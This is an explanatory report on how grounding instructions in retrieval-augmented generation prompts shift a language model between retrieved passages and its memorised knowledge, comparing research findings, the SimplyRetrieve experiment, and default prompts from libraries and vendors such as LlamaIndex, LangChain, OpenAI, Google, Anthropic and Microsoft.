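# How prompts make a language model rely on retrieved text or on its own memory

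## How a language model combines retrieved passages with what it has memorised

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, continuing from a text called the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Company chatbots that answer from internal files work this way, as do assistants that search the web.

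Retrieved passages add to what the model memorised in training without replacing it. The model therefore has two possible sources for many facts, and they sometimes disagree. Developers usually try to control which source it uses with a prompt instruction such as "use only the documents below". Such instructions change the model's answers, often considerably, but don't guarantee that the model will follow them.

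### From question to prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, had one network pick out the five or ten chunks most relevant to a question, and had another network write the answer. They combined the question with a chunk by joining the two texts into one input. Models are much larger now, but they still receive the question and retrieved text joined in this way.

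An invented company, Tarn Instruments, can serve as an example. Tarn publishes its staff handbook on the web. For years the handbook gave new parents 12 weeks of paid leave, and a language model trained in 2025 memorised that figure. In March 2026 Tarn raised the leave to 16 weeks. An employee now asks the company's chatbot how long parental leave lasts, and the system goes through roughly the stages that Aalto University's *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a course page, sets out:

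1. The employee types the question.
2. A search program compares the question with the handbook's pages, by shared keywords, by similarity of meaning or by both, and returns the closest few.
3. The system assembles a prompt from the question, those pages and a grounding instruction, the sentence that tells the model how to treat the pages relative to its memory.
4. The model writes an answer, ideally with a reference that the employee can check.

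The retrieved pages in the prompt are the *context*. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* advises placing them near the end of the prompt, after the standing instructions, because they may change from one request to the next. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines a model's *parametric knowledge* as the knowledge it acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This report calls that knowledge *memory*. A *closed-book answer* is one that the model gives from memory alone, with no context in the prompt.

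### One prediction, two sources

It is tempting to picture memory and context as two drawers, with the grounding instruction telling the model which one to open. The arithmetic is different. In the notation of Lewis and colleagues, the network that writes the answer gives every candidate for the next word a probability

$$p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a retrieved passage, $y_{1:i-1}$ the part of the answer already written, and $\theta$ the weights. Context enters through $z$ and memory through $\theta$, and a single number comes out. No separate term for memory exists that a developer could set to zero. The weights that hold Tarn's old 12-week figure also let the model understand the new page at all, for instance by treating "time off for a new baby" and "parental leave" as the same thing. A grounding instruction is simply more text to the right of the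 bar. It can make "16" more probable and "12" less so, but both remain candidates.

The 2020 system already relied partly on memory. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. The two sources can also alternate within a sentence. When the system wrote a text that mentioned Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, one document strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after that it hardly mattered which document the system drew on. Given only the opening words "The Sun" and no documents, the writing network still completed the title. This one example doesn't measure how often that happens, but it shows why an answer may not have a single source.

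Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured how strongly 31 models favour memorised facts over statements in the prompt. Their basic prompt places a false statement before a question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and they compare the probability of the memorised capital with that of the planted one. The balance depended heavily on features of the prompt unrelated to instructions. With the false statement held fixed, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. A grounding instruction is therefore only one of the features of a prompt that affect the answer, and a developer may not have noticed the others.

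Explicit instructions leave both sources in play too. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and supplied a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer. One instruction made the documents the primary source of truth even where they appeared mistaken. The other let the model's prior knowledge override them. With the edited answer near the beginning of the passage, GPT-5.6 adopted it on 20.4% of the questions under the document-first instruction and on 7.9% under the other. So the instruction mattered, by a factor of about two and a half. Yet on most questions the model did not give the planted answer even when told to put the documents first, and it sometimes gave that answer when free to reject it. (The remaining 79.6% is not a count of answers from memory, since it also takes in hedged replies and other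 errors.)

### Faithful answers and accurate answers

*Faithfulness* is an answer's agreement with the context, and *factual accuracy* is its agreement with the world. An answer can have one without the other, but people often confuse them because they coincide when the documents are good.

An answer can easily be faithful to the retrieved text without being true, or the reverse. As Zhou and colleagues put it, "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong". Suppose a company called Tarn has always required eight weeks' notice before parental leave, and the model memorised this correctly. When Tarn rewrote its handbook in 2026, someone typed "three weeks" by mistake. If an employee asks about the notice period and the search returns the faulty page, the model could answer "three weeks", which is faithful to the page but false, or "eight weeks", which is true but contradicts the page.

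A grounding instruction tells the model to answer from the retrieved text, so it can aim only to make the answer faithful to that text. The answer's accuracy then depends on the text's accuracy. Aalto University warns its students that asking for answers from specific documents does not guarantee that the model will comply or that the documents are right.

Researchers call a disagreement between context and memory a *knowledge conflict*. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example in which nobody has made an error. Argentina were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained between those dates memorised an answer that was correct at the time. The term also covers contradictions between passages, as when a search returns both the old handbook and the new one, and contradictions within memory, as when a model answers a rephrased question differently.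 Here it means a conflict between context and memory unless otherwise stated. *Judging Against the Reference*, a study of models that grade other models' answers, notes that user instructions and tool output can also conflict with memory, and that models can use too little or too much of the retrieved evidence.

### What each kind of prompt asks for

A *strict prompt* tells the model to prioritise the context or forbids outside knowledge. Strict prompts used in practice combine several demands, and not all of these prompts cover cases where the context lacks the answer. The table assumes a strict prompt that forbids outside knowledge and asks for *abstention*, a reply that the context does not contain the answer. A *permissive prompt* lets the model use its memory as well as the context.

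| Context | Memory | Case at Tarn | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Leave: current page, 16 weeks; memory, 12 | Answer 16 | Weigh both; 16 if the model trusts the page |
| Wrong | Right | Notice: mistyped page, 3 weeks; memory, 8 | Answer 3, which is false | Weigh both; 8 if the model trusts its memory |
| Right | Right | Notice: corrected page, 8 weeks; memory, 8 | Answer 8 | Answer 8 |
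| Wrong | Wrong | Leave: superseded page, 12 weeks; memory, 12 | Answer 12, which is false | Answer 12, which is false |
| Silent | Right | Notice: pages on travel expenses only; memory, 8 | Abstain | Answer 8 from memory |
| Silent | Wrong | Leave: pages on travel expenses only; memory, 12 | Abstain | Answer 12 from memory, which is false |

The top two rows show the trade-off between the prompts. The strict prompt gets the new leave policy right but repeats the typing error. The permissive prompt might get both right, but only if the model can tell which source to trust, and the prompt includes no guidance on that. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) defines two error rates. *Prior bias* is the rate of wrong answers when the context is right and the model's memory is wrong, and *context bias* is the rate when the context is wrong and the memory is right. With a standard RAG prompt, GPT-4o,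 a leading model of that year, gave the document's false value in 60.8% of cases where only its memory was right, and kept to its memory in 4.1% of cases where only the document was right. So models of that generation mostly erred by following the document.

Wu and colleagues insist on testing both rows because, if every passage in a test is false, a model can score perfectly by ignoring passages, and such a model would be useless to Tarn's employees. The same reasoning applies to any study of grounding prompts. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) similarly argues that methods for keeping models to the context reduce rigid adherence to memory but increase blind acceptance of flawed passages.

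No instruction helps in the fourth row, where the search has returned a superseded page and the model has memorised the same outdated figure. Their agreement looks like confirmation, and only a better search or a better-maintained document collection can fix the error.

When the context does not contain the answer, strict and permissive prompts ask for different things. Aalto University illustrates the strict version with a short creation myth as the context and the question "What is the capital of Finland?" The model replies "Insufficient information", although it could name Helsinki from memory. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models received a notice that no facts were available instead of the facts. They scored 0.035 under a strict prompt and 0.299 under a permissive prompt on the same questions, measured by F1, where 1 means perfect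 agreement with the correct answer. An instruction can evidently come close to stopping a model from using its memory when no passage competes with that memory. According to the study, this condition is created by an evaluation and not by a working pipeline, so the gap does not show how much accuracy a strict prompt loses when the search succeeds.

### Why operators want different things

Tarn's personnel department has good reasons to want answers from the context only. Many of its documents are private, so the model can at best guess their contents from memory. Others are newer than the model. The department is also responsible for what the chatbot tells people. If each answer rests on a handbook page, an employee can check it, and a clerk who finds a mistake can correct the page without retraining the model. OpenAI's guide gives two of the same reasons: access to proprietary or other data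 outside the training set, and the wish to confine answers to resources the developer has chosen. *SimplyRetrieve* (Ng, Miyashita and colleagues, 2023) makes this a design principle called *retrieval-centric generation*, in which the retriever supplies the facts and the model only interprets them. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that search while they reason, treats "grounding strictness" as one of the four main ways such systems differ.

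Other uses need both the retrieved text and the model's memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a reader who gives a model a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument. That answer should come from the article, but when the reader then asks what critics would object to, a model that kept to the article would be nearly useless, because an opinion piece can present misleading claims as established fact. The same shift could happen in a single conversation at Tarn if the employee went on to ask how 16 weeks compares with what other employers offer, which the handbook doesn't cover. A prompt that restricts the model to the handbook would leave the question unanswered, while one that lets it draw on memory would produce a reply that nobody in the personnel department could trace to a document. Which is worse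 depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer, so no single wording suits every operator.

### Why experimenters plant false passages

When a retrieved passage agrees with what the model has memorised, the answer does not show which one the model used. Suppose Tarn tests its strict prompt by asking about the notice period and supplying the corrected page, and the model answers "eight weeks". That proves very little about whether the prompt works, because the model would have given the same answer from memory.

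Experimenters avoid this problem by using a *counterfactual passage*, one edited to support a false answer. If the passage now says five weeks, a reply of "five" suggests that the model used the passage, and "eight" suggests that it used its memory. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question whose correct answer is the video game series *Tomb Raider*. When the passage was edited to support *Uncharted*, the model still answered *Tomb Raider* under the permissive instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one. Minder and colleagues pair each passage and question with two opposite instructions, and credit the model only if it gives the passage's false answer under one and the memorised answer under the other. A model that always follows the passage or always ignores it therefore scores zero.

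The test also needs a closed-book answer for comparison, because a model that follows the context may have no memorised answer to override. Fouilhé and colleagues found that their smaller models almost never gave the real author of a book when a false statement named someone else, but several of those models could not name any author in the set without the false statement either.

Planting falsehoods makes a test less realistic. Augenstein reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that a search really retrieves, and that synthetic test sets exaggerate their effect. Developers can therefore use a rate measured on edited passages to estimate how far an instruction can move a model once a conflict exists, but not how often conflicts will arise in use. Augenstein's group also found that models accept a false passage more readily when it concerns a fact that never changes than one that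 changes often. A test built on capital cities may therefore overstate how readily models follow the context. Tarn's leave policy is a fact that can change. An up-to-date page matters most for such facts, but this evidence suggests that the model is also less ready to accept it.

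## The first demonstration: two prompts in a company question-answering tool

In the summer of 2023, Ng and colleagues at Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, released SimplyRetrieve, a free program that answers questions using a company's own documents. It runs on a single graphics processor, so a company can keep private files on its own machines. Most of their paper describes the software, but it also includes a small experiment in which the team changed only the grounding instruction and compared the answers.

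### A division of labour between search and model

Ng and colleagues coined the name retrieval-centric generation for leaving the facts to the search program. A model that need not store facts could be smaller, they argued, and keeping it to the supplied text might reduce fabrication. (Kioxia sells storage, and the team adds that falling storage prices make very large document collections practical.)

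Ng and colleagues narrowed the meaning of RAG to the more permissive approach, in which the model mixes its own knowledge with the passages, and contrasted it with retrieval-centric generation. Both approaches in their experiment use the same model, search program and documents, so their finding that retrieval-centric generation beat RAG means that one instruction beat another. Elsewhere, RAG usually has a broader meaning that covers both approaches.

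Later that year, in *Knowledge Retrieval Takes Center Stage*, Gadi Singer of Intel Labs applied the new term to models rather than prompts. Developers would train these models specifically to interpret unfamiliar documents, and Singer expected their accuracy to approach 100%. The Kioxia experiment can't support that forecast because the team used an existing model without training it further.

### Two instructions and a question about factories

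The team built its document collection from Kioxia's website and used Wizard-Vicuna-13B, a freely downloadable model with 13 billion weights, a modest size even then. For each question, the search program returned five passages. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0, so the model always chose the most probable next word. The finished prompt contained the passages, then the instruction, then the question.

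The strict instruction was "answer the following question with the provided knowledge." The permissive one was "answer the following question. You may use the provided knowledge." In a third condition, the team turned off the search and collected closed-book answers.

The two instructions differ in whether the model must use the passages or may use them. Neither mentions the model's memory or covers the case where the passages lack the answer. The strict one calls for an answer "with" the passages but doesn't forbid outside knowledge, so a model that added a remembered fact to a retrieved one would not clearly have violated it. An appendix lists a stricter version, "only use the provided knowledge to answer the following question", but the paper reports no results for it.

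One of the questions was "where is Kioxia's factory?" Under the strict prompt, the model correctly named Yokkaichi and Kitakami, both in Japan. Under the permissive prompt, it listed factories in Japan, Thailand, Malaysia, China and the United States, with Yokkaichi as the main site. The four foreign locations are false, and the answer omitted Kitakami. With no passages, the model put the main plant in Yamagata, also in Japan, and added sites in Thailand and the Philippines that supposedly made Blu-ray discs and DVDs. Ng and colleagues count this answer as false.

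Because the closed-book answer was wrong, the two correct cities almost certainly came from the passages, and the team didn't need a counterfactual passage to show this. The source of the false countries is less certain. Ng and colleagues attribute them to the model mixing in its own knowledge of the company. This is plausible, and Thailand appears in the closed-book answer, but Malaysia, China and the United States do not. The paper omits the five passages, so a reader can't rule out that the website mentioned overseas offices and the model mistook them for factories.

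The question also suits a strict prompt unusually well, because the page was right and the model's memory was wrong, as with Tarn's new parental leave policy. The experiment has no case like Tarn's mistyped notice period, where a model given a strict prompt would have repeated the error. The team chose which answers to print, and the paper does not give the number of questions they tried. Singer, retelling the factory story, cautioned that it was "only one example" and that a more permissive approach, or no retrieval, might give correct answers in other situations.

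### Ten questions and a word-overlap score

To compare the conditions numerically, the team used another model, Llama-2-13B-chat, to write ten questions with reference answers based on passages from the website. SimplyRetrieve then answered the questions under each condition.

| Condition | Instruction | Rouge-L | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | "answer the following question with the provided knowledge." | 0.413 | 11.67 |
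| Permissive prompt | "answer the following question. You may use the provided knowledge." | 0.359 | 18.41 |
| No retrieval | None about passages | 0.186 | 17.22 |

Rouge-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, allowing for gaps, relative to the lengths of the two texts. If the longest shared sequence has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the common version of the score is

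$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. Ng and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

The difference between retrieval and no retrieval is easy to believe, because passages roughly doubled the score under either prompt. Some questions also concern details that a small model is unlikely to have memorised, such as when a new Kioxia plant began operating. The gap of 0.054 between the two prompts is much harder to interpret.

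One of the ten questions, which asks for the group's revenue in fiscal year 21, shows why. The reference answer that Ng and colleagues print is a 19-word sentence that opens with "According to the passage" and ends with the figure of 1,526.5 billion yen. A model that replied only "1,526.5 billion yen" would be right, but would score 6/22, or 0.27, by the formula above. A model that reproduced the sentence without its first four words, but put the revenue at 900 billion yen, would be wrong and would score 28/34, or 0.82. Swapping one of these answers for the other would move the ten-question average by 0.055, which is as large as the whole gap between the prompts.

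An answer's length also affects its score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect false answers, found that correct but wordy answers are the most frequent source of error in Rouge scoring. If the reference answer is just "1813", a full sentence giving 1813 as the year of *Pride and Prejudice* scores badly. Answers longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, the usual pass mark, whether or not they were true. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also found that word-matching scores tend to penalise longer answers.

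This may have helped the strict prompt. Its answers contained 36% fewer tokens on average than the closed-book ones, and Ng and colleagues attribute the faster responses to this. They give no token count for the permissive prompt's answers, but the two prompts are almost equally long, so the permissive one probably took 6.7 seconds more per question because its answers were longer. The bias could also have favored longer answers here, since half of Kioxia's reference answers exceed 40 words and short replies to those questions lose marks, as the revenue example shows. Without the individual answers, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

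Word overlap has some value as a measure, at least for factual questions. When Xian and colleagues compared Rouge-L with people's ratings, the correlation averaged 0.56 on factual questions about Wikipedia pages, but it was about zero (−0.08) on open-ended questions from a public advice site. The Kioxia set contains both kinds, such as a factual question about revenue and an open-ended one about the company's approach to social responsibility.

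Llama-2 wrote the reference answers from the website's text, and half of them begin with a phrase such as "According to the passage" or "Based on the text". An answer that stays close to the website's wording will tend to score well, so even a perfect version of the score would have measured faithfulness to that text more than accuracy.

### Explicit prompt-weighting

SimplyRetrieve has another control over the balance between passages and memory, called *explicit prompt-weighting*. The user sets a percentage, and the program puts only that share of the retrieved text into the prompt. At 50%, the model receives only the first half.

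An instruction adds a sentence to the prompt and leaves every passage in place, so its effect depends on how the model responds to that sentence. Explicit prompt-weighting removes text, which then can't influence the answer however the model behaves. The name is slightly misleading, because the model may still follow the remaining half completely or override it, rather than giving it half as much weight. The program also cuts text by position, without checking which sentences matter. If the 16-week figure in Tarn's handbook fell in the discarded half, the model would have only the outdated 12-week figure from its memory, and a strict instruction could not recover the new one. Ng and colleagues mention a method closer to real weighting, which adjusts the influence of individual tokens, but they left it for later work.

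Ng and colleagues illustrate the control with a question about what Kioxia did in image classification (sorting pictures by computer). Under the strict prompt with all the retrieved text, the model described a high-capacity storage device for the image data that AI systems need. With half the text, it returned one phrase about deploying "Memory-centric AI with high capacity storage", which closely matches part of a page title on Kioxia's website. They judged this answer incomplete but accurate. Without retrieval, the model made up a new algorithm and claimed it was 82.7% accurate on a well-known image test. They don't report an answer to this question under the permissive prompt.

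The ten-question test produced a score for each setting, always with the strict instruction. Passing on a tenth of the text gave 0.275, already better than no retrieval, and passing on half gave 0.414. Ng and colleagues describe performance beyond that point as relatively stable, but their figures move about a good deal:

| Share of retrieved text | Rouge-L | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 12.46 |
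| 60% | 0.331 | 11.36 |
| 70% | 0.392 | 13.56 |
| 80% | 0.306 | 16.32 |
| 90% | 0.378 | 13.13 |
| 100% | 0.413 | 11.67 |

It's hard to see why the model should do so much worse with 80% of the text than with 70%, then better with 90%. Small changes to the prompt probably altered a few answers, which is enough to shift an average over only ten questions. Setting the temperature to 0 removes chance from the choice of words, but it doesn't stop changes to the prompt from altering the answers. Ng and colleagues warn users that slight changes to a prompt or question can produce different answers.

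The score drops by 0.086 from 70% to 80%, even though the instruction is the same. The strict and permissive prompts differ by only 0.054, so there is little reason to attribute that difference to their wording. The factory answers still illustrate well what a permissive prompt can let into an answer, but estimating how often that happens required later controlled comparisons with more questions and several models.

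## What grounding prompts say in libraries, developer guides and products

Kioxia's prompt does not address the model's memory or questions that the passages leave unanswered. The prompts that software libraries and AI companies publish usually cover at least one of these. They are good evidence of what developers start from, though developers may rewrite a template before using it. Publishers rarely report how often a model follows the instructions, so the prompts are poor evidence of what works.

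### Four separate demands

A strict prompt can tell the model to follow the context where it conflicts with memory, to use no outside knowledge, to abstain when the context doesn't contain the answer, and to cite or quote the text that supports its answer. People often treat these instructions as one because a single sentence can contain several of them.

A prompt that bans outside knowledge implies that the model should follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with memory. But if the prompt says only that the handbook takes priority, Tarn's chatbot could still add what it remembers about parental leave at other companies. A ban also doesn't specify what the model should do when the handbook pages lack the answer. Unless a prompt requires a citation for every claim, the model can include remembered facts alongside the cited ones.

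### Default templates in software libraries

Programmers usually build a retrieval system from a library, a collection of ready-made code, which often supplies a prompt that the model receives unless the programmer replaces it. LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* shows one such default, in which the retrieved text is followed by the line "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query." This bans outside knowledge and makes no other demand. If someone asked about parental leave and Tarn's search returned only pages on travel expenses, the model would have nothing it was allowed to answer from and no instruction to say so.

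LlamaIndex's *Chat Prompts Customization* shows the longer version that the library uses for conversational models. The same line follows a system message, a set of standing instructions for the conversation. This message tells the model to "Always answer the query using the provided context information, and not prior knowledge." It also tells the model never to refer directly to the context and to avoid phrases such as "Based on the context". These rules presumably make replies sound more natural, but they discourage citation. An employee would read "16 weeks" with no mention of the page it came from. Tarn could display the retrieved pages beside the answer, but that would show what the search found, not which page the model used. The words "Always answer" also discourage abstention.

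The LangChain library has two default prompts that differ in how they treat outside knowledge. One, *system_template*, contains an instruction to use the retrieved text, followed by "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". It doesn't forbid answering from memory, and its condition depends on what the model knows, regardless of what the retrieved text contains. If the search returned nothing useful, a model that had memorised Tarn's old 12-week figure could reasonably count that as knowing the answer and give it.

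The other template, LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL*, is almost word for word the same as the LlamaIndex line. It tells the model not to use prior knowledge and doesn't mention the option of declining to answer. LangChain uses the first template when it puts all the passages into one prompt, and the second when it goes through them one at a time and refines the answer. A programmer who switches procedures because the documents are long might change the grounding instruction without noticing.

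The default prompt in Swiftide's *Generating An Answer*, from the documentation of a Rust programming library, reads "Do not include any information that is not in the provided context". It also instructs the model to state when the context can't answer the question. A model that has memorised the 12 weeks should therefore still abstain if the context doesn't contain that figure. The prompt contains no instruction to cite sources.

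Libraries also publish permissive examples. An older version of LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* tells the model to answer from the context and "also using your own knowledge", and lets it answer on its own if the context isn't helpful. The matching older version of LlamaIndex's *Chat Prompts Customization* has the same stated aim of making the model always answer, even when the context doesn't help, but its question template keeps the words "and not prior knowledge". If the context doesn't contain the answer, a model that must always answer has to either ignore those words or make something up.

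### What model developers recommend

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model from April 2025, sets a strict and a permissive instruction side by side under the heading "Tuning Context Reliance". The strict one begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query." If the model doesn't know the answer from that context, it must reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists. (Confusingly, a comment above this version labels it "for internal knowledge", although the guide has just used "internal" for what the model itself knows.)

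The permissive one makes the context the default source, but lets the model add some of its own knowledge "if other basic knowledge is needed to answer, and you're confident in the answer". This permission is narrower than Kioxia's "You may use the provided knowledge", which made even using the passages optional. But it relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is correct. A model that had learned Tarn's old leave policy from many copies of the handbook might be very confident that the answer is 12 weeks.

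According to OpenAI, the choice depends on the task, since some questions need the model's own knowledge to connect ideas, while others call for the documents alone. For agents, systems in which the model can call tools such as a file search, the guide also includes an instruction to use those tools to read the relevant files when information is missing, rather than guess. Tarn's chatbot could then search the handbook again before deciding whether to abstain.

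Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has the most emphatic wording. It warns that the model may go back to its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. To prevent this, Google recommends declaring the context the only source of truth for the session. The sample prompt tells a "strictly grounded assistant" not to use "your own knowledge or common sense" and to say that information is unavailable if the context doesn't state the exact answer.

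The same prompt says "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts". Elsewhere in the guide, Google advises against this kind of instruction because a broad "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic logic or arithmetic. It recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the text but not to use external information. Suppose a Tarn employee whose 16 weeks of leave start on 1 June asks for the return date. The handbook doesn't contain "21 September", so a model that followed the sample prompt would report that the information is unavailable, while one that followed Google's other advice would calculate the date.

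Google's sample also tells the model to treat anything absent from the context as "completely untruthful". Taken literally, this means a claim is false if the context doesn't mention it. If the handbook doesn't mention a staff car park, the model might tell an employee that Tarn has none, although the prompt's last sentence tells it to reply that the information isn't available.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives a simpler example. A user asks about a slowly blinking yellow light on a router, and the prompt supplies a troubleshooting table with the instruction "Respond with only the text provided." The printed reply copies the right two sentences from the table. The model still drew on its memory to match "blinking slowly" in the question with "slowly pulsing" in the table. The prompt has no instruction for cases where the table doesn't list the user's light.

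Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* presents the demands as separate techniques for its Claude models. In one example, Claude is asked to analyze a report on a company acquisition and may say that it lacks enough information, but the prompt doesn't ban outside knowledge. In another, Claude must write a press release "using only information from these product briefs and market reports", then find a direct quotation for each claim and delete any claim without one, leaving empty brackets in its place. A ban on general knowledge appears separately, in a list of advanced techniques.

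In a third example, Claude extracts quotations from a company's privacy policy and judges whether the policy complies with European and Californian privacy law. Claude must base the analysis only on those quotations, but the prompt doesn't include the laws, so Claude has to remember what they require. "Only" evidently limits the evidence about the policy, not the use of legal knowledge. A human reader would understand this at once, but the prompt doesn't state it.

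Anthropic says that letting Claude admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no figure. In a 2025 version of the page, it added that the techniques don't eliminate hallucinations, its term for false or unsupported statements, and told readers to check critical information. OpenAI is more confident about steering GPT-4.1. It says one firm, clear sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct unwanted behaviour, but still tells developers to test their own prompts.

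OpenAI and Google also give different advice about where to put instructions. For long contexts, OpenAI recommends putting them before and after the documents, or only before if they appear once. Google recommends putting the most important restrictions last, because Gemini 3 may drop a prohibition that comes too early in a complex request. Each company is describing its own model, so a developer who moves a prompt from one to the other may have to rearrange it.

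### Switches in products

Some products offer this choice as a setting. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service that connects OpenAI's models to a company's documents, has one called "Limit responses to your data". By default it is on, and the model "attempts to only rely on your documents". Turning it off lets the model supplement the documents with its own knowledge. Microsoft is retiring the service, which now supports only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, but its documentation is unusually informative about what such a setting does.

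The setting in Azure OpenAI On Your Data that limits answers to the developer's data works largely by adding text to the prompt. Microsoft explains that the prompt is shorter when the limit is off because the model receives fewer instructions. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* says the setting "isn't a hard switch" and only encourages the model to stay within the data. For developers who have turned the limit on and still get answers to unrelated questions, the page suggests turning it on, which they have already done. It also suggests adding a sentence telling the model that it is "also allowed" to answer from the retrieved documents, which reads more like an extra permission than a restriction.

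The remaining suggestion is to increase a different setting called "strictness", which controls how aggressively the search discards passages that don't closely match the question. This changes which passages reach the model but doesn't directly affect how the model should treat them.

Microsoft also suggests that developers repeat critical rules in their own system message. Its sample tells the model to use only retrieved documents, "without using your knowledge", and to cite them for every claim. If the documents can't answer the question, the model should "explain the reasoning behind why documents are relevant to user queries". This is an odd request when the documents don't contain the answer, and it doesn't tell the model to abstain. Microsoft calls the system message "only guidance". The service also cuts off messages above a length limit, so a rule at the end of a very long one may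 never reach the model.

Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool companies use to build their own chatbots, has a setting called "Use general knowledge". Microsoft tells developers to turn it off if they want the chatbot to rely only on the sources they chose. When the setting is on, the chatbot uses both those sources and general knowledge, according to Microsoft's support site. Microsoft calls the option "Allow ungrounded responses" in an overview of the product.

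An undated Microsoft support article describes a chatbot that kept mixing learned knowledge into its answers after a customer had turned off the setting that allows this. Microsoft suggests that the system "may not effectively compartmentalize knowledge sources" and that the setting may not be working as intended. The article doesn't establish how common the problem is or whether Microsoft has since fixed it.

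Custom agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot have a more modestly named switch, `discourage_model_knowledge`. Microsoft's *Declarative agent manifest object*, which defines the agent configuration file format, places it in a group of settings for "injecting special instructions into the prompt". So this switch, too, is a grounding instruction that Microsoft wrote for the developer. It is off by default, whereas the Azure limit is on, so a company using both products with their default settings would get a different policy from each.

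### The prompts compared

The table lists each prompt's explicit instructions. A dash means the prompt doesn't cover that point, and "implied" means the answer follows from the prompt's ban on outside knowledge.

| Prompt | Context wins a conflict | Outside knowledge | If the context is silent | Citation or quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex, standard default | Implied | Forbidden | — | — |
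| LlamaIndex, chat default | Implied | Forbidden | "Always answer" | Must not mention the context |
| LlamaIndex, permissive example | — | Allowed | Answer from memory | — |
| LangChain, all passages at once | — | — | Abstain if the model doesn't know | — |
| LangChain, passages in turn | Implied | Forbidden | — | — |
| Swiftide, default | Implied | Forbidden | Abstain | — |
| OpenAI, strict | Implied | Forbidden | Abstain in a set sentence | — |
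| OpenAI, permissive | Context is the default | Allowed if basic and the model is confident | Answer from memory if confident | — |
| Google, "strictly grounded" | Yes | Forbidden, with common sense | Abstain | — |
| Google, router example | Implied | Forbidden | — | — |
| Anthropic, acquisition report | — | — | Abstain | — |
| Anthropic, press release | Implied | Forbidden | Delete the claim | Find a quotation for every claim |
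| Microsoft, Azure sample | Implied | Forbidden | Explain why the documents are relevant | Cite for every claim |

The Swiftide default and the LlamaIndex chat default could both fairly be called strict. But when Tarn's search fails, Swiftide's prompt calls for a statement that the question can't be answered from the context, while LlamaIndex's calls for an answer. A result obtained with one strict prompt therefore may not hold for another.

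### From best-effort to hard grounding

Poudel and colleagues' review places whole systems on a scale by how strictly they tie answers to the evidence. With *best-effort grounding*, retrieved text informs the answer, but individual claims need no explicit support. *Soft grounding* discourages unsupported claims without ruling them out, for example by using rewards in training or having the model revise its draft. *Hard grounding* requires the system to support or cite its claims, and to revise or withhold them when it can't find adequate evidence.

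The permissive prompts from OpenAI and LlamaIndex are best-effort, and so is LangChain's template for reading all passages at once. The strict prompts are harder to classify. They discourage unsupported claims without preventing them, which fits the description of soft grounding, but Poudel and colleagues don't list a plain instruction among the mechanisms for it. Their comparison includes four main systems that work by prompting without further training, and they class three of these as best-effort. A strict prompt alone probably rates no higher than soft. Anthropic's press-release prompt fits that rating best because it includes a revision step.

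Stronger wording can't turn any of these into hard grounding, because the scale is based on what a system enforces. OpenAI's strict instruction specifies the exact sentence to use when an answer is missing, but this only makes the model more likely to use it. Suppose Tarn adopts the instruction, the search returns only travel pages, and the model answers a question about notice with "eight weeks" from memory. The employee receives that answer because no part of the system compares it with the pages.

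Asking the model to check its own answer helps only as far as its checking is accurate. In the press-release example, Claude writes the claims, looks for the quotations and decides what to delete, so a quotation it misread or invented could survive. A separate program could search the documents for the quoted words and block the answer if they were missing. LangChain's current guide also describes "rubric-checked grounding", in which a second model grades whether the retrieved material supports the answer. But, as Poudel and colleagues point out, automated judgments of support can be unreliable, and a system that withholds unsupported claims may answer fewer questions when retrieval fails.

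Their example of hard grounding is GopherCite, which its developers trained to support answers with quotations and to abstain when it lacks support. They class all 13 main systems in their comparison as best-effort or soft. They found no eligible study that changed only the strictness of grounding in such a system, so the benefit of stricter grounding remains unmeasured for the systems they reviewed.

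## Wording experiments with passages that contradict the model's memory

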